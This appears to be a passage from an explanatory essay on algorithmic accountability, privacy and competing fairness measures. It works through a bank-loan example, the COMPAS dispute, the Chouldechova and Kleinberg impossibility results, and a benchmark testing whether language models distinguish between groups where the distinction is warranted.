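For accountability, Slavkovik relies on the political scientist Mark Bovens and on Maranke Wieringa, who reviewed 242 articles on the subject. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the loan case the actor is the bank, perhaps along with the company that sold it the program. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, so the bank may have to explain itself differently to a court and to a consumer group. Slavkovik observes that individual users have no category of their own and are grouped under "civil society", which is a weakness when the complaint comes from a single applicant.

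Slavkovik distinguishes accountability from liability and auditability, which people often confuse with it. Liability concerns who is legally at fault after a violation, and auditability is whether a system or organisation can be inspected against laws and norms. A bank could pay damages or pass an inspection without ever replying to the applicant. Both liability and auditability are hard to establish when developers write a program in one country, run it on servers in a second and affect people in a third.

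Slavkovik gives the example of an employee who claims expenses with an illegible handwritten receipt. A person in the finance department would contact the employee, explain the difficulty and perhaps suggest a bank statement as a substitute. If text-recognition software handles the claim, the employee learns only that one item has no receipt. The employee must then sort out the problem instead of the department, with less power to solve it. Better software could identify the receipt it failed to read, but the employee would still need to reach a person who could accept the bank statement.

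From this she derives a test. If the forum has enough power to demand accountability, an algorithm is accountable when it is clear:

1. who can change how the algorithm operates;
2. who can answer questions about how it works;
3. how the forum can reach these people;
4. how the forum can find out whether they received and evaluated a requested change, and then made it or had good reason to reject it.

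A bank could be open and give good explanations and still fail every part of this test. It might publish its formula and correctly tell the applicant that her recorded debt of €15,000 led to the refusal, when she owes only €5,000 and a credit agency has recorded the wrong figure. She knows what went wrong, but nobody has to correct it. The call centre cannot alter a decision, the software supplier refers her to the bank, and the bank refers her to the agency.

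Slavkovik concedes that the items on her list look more like properties of a society than of an algorithm. In her account, the software can help by including usable contact information in its interface and by being built so that engineers can change it later. People and institutions have to provide the rest. A program can display a telephone number, but it can't oblige anyone to answer the call or give that person the authority to reverse a refusal. The socio-technical critics discussed in the previous section have their strongest case here.

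Her four conditions also omit the possibility of consequences, which is part of the Bovens definition she starts from. She instead assumes from the start that the forum has power, which makes the test easier to apply but leaves out the part that a bank has most reason to resist.

Law can supply some of that power. Slavkovik cites Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. More recent American laws apply to developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. In Bovens's terms, a framework is an account the developer gives in advance, an incident report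 is one it gives afterwards, and an auditor can check whether either is true. These duties fall on companies and would do little for someone in a dispute with her bank.

### Privacy and judgement by resemblance

The regulator in the loan case needs records of many applicants, which those applicants may not want others to see. Following Tobias Matzner and Carsten Ochs, Slavkovik treats privacy as a right, originally the right to be left alone, and more broadly a right to act without unwanted scrutiny. She also calls it ambivalent, since protecting one person's privacy can limit someone else's rights.

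One of Slavkovik's concerns is how easily information moves. A person may happily disclose their sexual preferences to a dating app but be harmed if the same data reaches a job-search app. She thinks regulation may not be enough unless people also have technical means of controlling their data.

Besides k-anonymity she mentions *differential privacy*, which she also classes as a property of data sets. It is in fact a property of the procedure that releases results. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

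Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, including one applicant's record can make any published result at most about 11% more likely. A bank could meet this standard by adding suitable random noise to its statistics, and a mathematician could prove that it met the standard. This may be the property in the chapter that is closest to what Slavkovik asks for in her abstract.

Her other concern is that people can learn general patterns and apply them to individuals, which differential privacy does not prevent. She imagines a country in which 99% of people are compulsive thieves, and says it would still be unjust to jail a traveller at the border for carrying that country's passport. Likewise, a school should not treat a student as having failed because a program predicts that he will fail. In her view, it is unjust to judge people by predictions, but not to make the predictions. She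 doesn't say how far this extends. A bank that lends on the basis of credit history also judges an applicant partly by what similar people did, and few would want it to ignore the risk of default altogether.

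## Fairness and its competing definitions

A bank that judges applicants by what similar people did can end up refusing one group far more often than another, even if nobody at the bank intends it. Whether that is unfair depends on what "fair" means. In her 2022 tutorial, Slavkovik describes fairness as ensuring that decision-making algorithms treat similar individuals similarly, and similar groups too. The chapter starts with fairness as a research field, which defines, evaluates and tries to improve the fairness of decisions made by AI algorithms. She warns that an algorithm can satisfy a fairness measure and still be unjust, even though fairness sounds like the algorithmic form of the ethical principle of justice.

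Slavkovik also thinks concern about fairness should extend beyond machine learning and decisions. Her example is an automatic soap dispenser that responds only to white hands. It doesn't learn or make decisions about people, but it still does harm in a multicultural society.

### Where bias comes from

Slavkovik defines algorithmic bias as a discrepancy between the decisions people should have received and the ones the algorithm gave them. If two groups of students do equally well in a course but a grading program gives high marks to only one, the program is biased.

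Some bias comes from skewed training data. Companies often collect and trade data before anyone knows how it will be used, so a program may learn from one population and then be applied to another. If a firm has employed only men, for instance, a hiring program may learn that being male predicts good work and reject women. Other bias comes from the way an algorithm is built or used, and Slavkovik notes that the two sources often reinforce each other.

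Slavkovik uses "discrimination" to describe an algorithm's reliance on a feature that should not affect the decision, such as race. Lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, intentionally treating someone differently because they belong to a protected group, from *disparate impact*, where a practice harms members of that group more often than others. A bank that deletes race from its records avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but its decisions may still have a disparate impact because postcodes can reveal much of the same information.

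Slavkovik's definition of bias assumes that somebody knows which decisions people should have received. A teacher can check a grade by marking the exam again, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Court records have a similar gap, since they show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime.

### Measures for individuals and for groups

Slavkovik reports that one survey lists 17 measures of fairness in machine learning and another considers 20. She explains the main division between these measures without formulas.

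*Individual fairness* means treating similar people similarly. If s(x) is the probability that the bank approves applicant x, and d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 for how much applicants x and y differ in relevant ways, the requirement is

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If the distance d between two applicants is only 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. The bank in the previous section, which approved everyone with a score of 50 or more, would fail this test because an applicant who scored 50 was certain to get a loan and a nearly identical one who scored 49.9 was certain not to. It is harder to choose d. Slavkovik says that people have to agree on a measure of similarity for each task, and whether a ten-year difference in age should count is a moral question.

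*Group fairness* means that some statistic is the same or nearly the same for every protected group. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group, A or B.

- **Equal selection rates.** The bank approves the same share of each group: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- **Equal error rates.** Among people who would not repay, the bank approves the same share of each group: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B). This share is the *false positive rate* (FPR). Among people who would repay, the bank refuses the same share of each group: Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B). This share is the *false negative rate* (FNR).
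- **Equal precision.** Among the people it approves, the same share of each group repays: Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). Another name for precision is *positive predictive value* (PPV).

A public dispute in 2016 arose from the difference between the last two definitions. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed both statistical claims using the records of 6,150 defendants.

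### Why the measures conflict

The chapter mentions the conflict without an example, so this one is invented. Groups A and B each contain 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. In each group, the bank's program approves 80% of the applicants who would repay, and 80% of the applicants it approves repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
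| Non-repayers approved | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

Members of group B can complain that the bank approves them much less often. But 20% of the people it refused in group A (10 of 50) would have repaid, compared with 5% (4 of 80) in group B, so members of group A can complain too.

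Improving one measure makes another worse. The bank could equalise the false positive rates by approving 16 people in group B who would not repay, but then half of its 32 borrowers in that group would default. It could equalise the selection rates by approving 50 people in group B, but only 20 people in the group would repay, so at least 30 of those approved would default. If it instead cut approvals in group A to 20, it would refuse at least 30 people who would have repaid.

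This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. Suppose a share p of a group would repay, which statisticians call its *base rate*. Approved repayers then make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and approved non-repayers make up (1 − p)FPR. Precision fixes the ratio between them, since for every approved repayer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved non-repayers. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR = (1 − PPV)/PPV × p(1 − FNR),

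and dividing by 1 − p gives the identity in Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program never approves someone who would not repay, in which case both are zero.

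In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of their three conditions, *calibration within groups*, requires that, in each group, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. The other two, called balance conditions, require that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that non-repayers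 also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly.

A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. If repayers average x and non-repayers average y in both groups, then

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or p × (1 − x + y) = y.

Two different values of p can both satisfy this only if y = 0 and x = 1, so every repayer scores 1 and every non-repayer scores 0. The calculation does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a loan officer or a judge who estimates probabilities by intuition.

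A longer list of measures would not help either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on any finite checklist and still fail some further test. This standard is very demanding, because it counts any statistical difference between the groups as a possible violation, including differences that nobody would find objectionable. But the result does mean that a developer whose system satisfied all 17 or 20 measures in the surveys Slavkovik cites would not have proved it fair. The paper also shows that, when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of the three main group criteria, which correspond roughly to equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal precision.

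### Who chooses the measure?

These results limit how far the chapter can turn principles into properties that people can specify and check. Each group measure is precise enough to calculate, and once someone has chosen one, software can do much of the remaining work. Slavkovik mentions Aequitas, a University of Chicago toolkit that evaluates a program by several measures, and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which can also reduce bias by changing the training data, the learning process or the finished output. Neither toolkit can determine which measure a bank or a court ought to satisfy.

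Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise leaves practitioners to choose the trade-off for each context. Context still rules out some options. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring or university admissions, where the law may require them, but finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. When a school offers extra tutoring to pupils at risk of failing, the false negative rate matters most, because it measures the share of pupils needing help whom the school misses.

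Slavkovik says people need ways to resolve such conflicts fairly, but proposes none in the chapter. A fair procedure is also difficult to define. If the bank's applicants voted on which measure to use, for example, the larger group could choose the one that favoured its own members.

Slavkovik also says that an algorithm can become fairer only by becoming less correct. This claim is too strong. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) cites work on four public-policy problems in which researchers equalised false negative rates without losing precision.

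Slavkovik's warning that fairness measures do not guarantee justice is more convincing. Following Chouldechova and Aaron Roth, she points out that group measures protect only the "average" member of a group. For example, a bank could approve every man from the city and every woman from the countryside, and refuse everyone else. If the four subgroups were the same size, the selection rate would be 50% for both sexes and both regions, but no woman from the city could get a loan.

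### Approximate fairness and different decisions

Few banks or courts need two rates to match exactly, so Bell and colleagues asked how often false positive rates, false negative rates and precision can all be nearly equal between two groups. They found many possible models that keep each difference within five percentage points, even when the groups' base rates are as much as 20 points apart. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that satisfied all three constraints. In loan data from Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men were at risk of default, they found suitable selections however many people they chose. In results from a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, they found none. A small gap in base rates did not guarantee a suitable selection, since they also found none for a Ukrainian-language exam with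 rates of 4% and 11%.

This shows that fair selections often exist, but not that a bank could find them. The search program used each person's actual outcome, which a bank doesn't know when it has to decide.

The invented loan example suggests that the extra room comes from more accurate prediction. Suppose a better program still approves 40 repayers in group A and 16 in group B, but now approves only two non-repayers in A and one in B. Precision is 95% in A and 94% in B, the false positive rates are 4% and about 1%, and the false negative rates are still equal. The groups are now within five points of each other on all three measures, but only because the program makes 3 bad loans instead of 14. Their selection rates remain far apart, at 42% and 17%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version of this result, showing that their three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates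 are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

The conflict may also depend on what a program predicts. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that results proved for yes-or-no outcomes do not always hold for predictions of a quantity, such as income, although similar trade-offs arise under some conditions.

A more radical reply is to change the decision itself. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, observe that the impossibility results treat base rates as fixed, although people may change their behaviour in response to the stakes. In their design, an institution first adds randomness to its classifications until both groups have the same error rates. It then adjusts each group's rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. For example, a tax office might vary its fines until both groups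 complied equally often. Its decisions could then have equal error rates and equal precision across the groups.

The drawback is that two people who receive the same decision may pay different fines. Penn and Patty note that income-scaled penalties and means-tested benefits already work somewhat like this, and that equal penalties are also possible in many circumstances. But their argument is a mathematical model that assumes people can respond to penalties, and a borrower who has lost her job can't repay just because the bank has raised the penalty.

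*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which looks beyond the algorithm to the social inequalities behind different base rates and the harm that a decision does to the people it disadvantages. It applies this approach to reforming how defendants are treated before trial. In the loan case, a bank might ask why so few people in group B can repay, and whether smaller loans or longer terms would help. The three group measures would still help find the disparity, but they would not determine the remedy.

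### When different treatment is right

All of these measures require a decision about a person and an outcome to compare it with, but a language model often just writes text. Slavkovik covers part of this problem by distinguishing *allocation harm*, in which someone unjustly loses an opportunity, from *representational harm*, in which a system reinforces a damaging portrayal of a group. Her examples of representational harm include language software that associates professions with one gender and an image search for "gamer" that returns only young men in dark rooms. She adds that it is unclear who should correct such portrayals, because a correction can introduce new harms.

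Developers have often tested language models by changing the group named in a question and checking that the answer stays the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded a model for ignoring differences between groups. But sometimes the right answer depends on such a difference. For example, a synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an employee's hijab, but not for a baseball cap.

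Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. They score a model in two ways:

- *Difference awareness* is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers correctly.
- *Contextual awareness* is C/(C + W), where C is the number of those correct answers and W is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups when it should treat them the same.

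A model with 600 correct answers out of 1,000 and 200 unwarranted distinctions would score 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness.

Half of the test sets concern facts, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation, and half concern values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. Many people would dispute some of the answers in the values half, so Wang and colleagues let users choose the test sets that match their own values and advise against averaging the results.

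They tested ten models in late 2024, all since superseded. Two that scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences had the opposite effect, and the models began to draw distinctions where none belonged.
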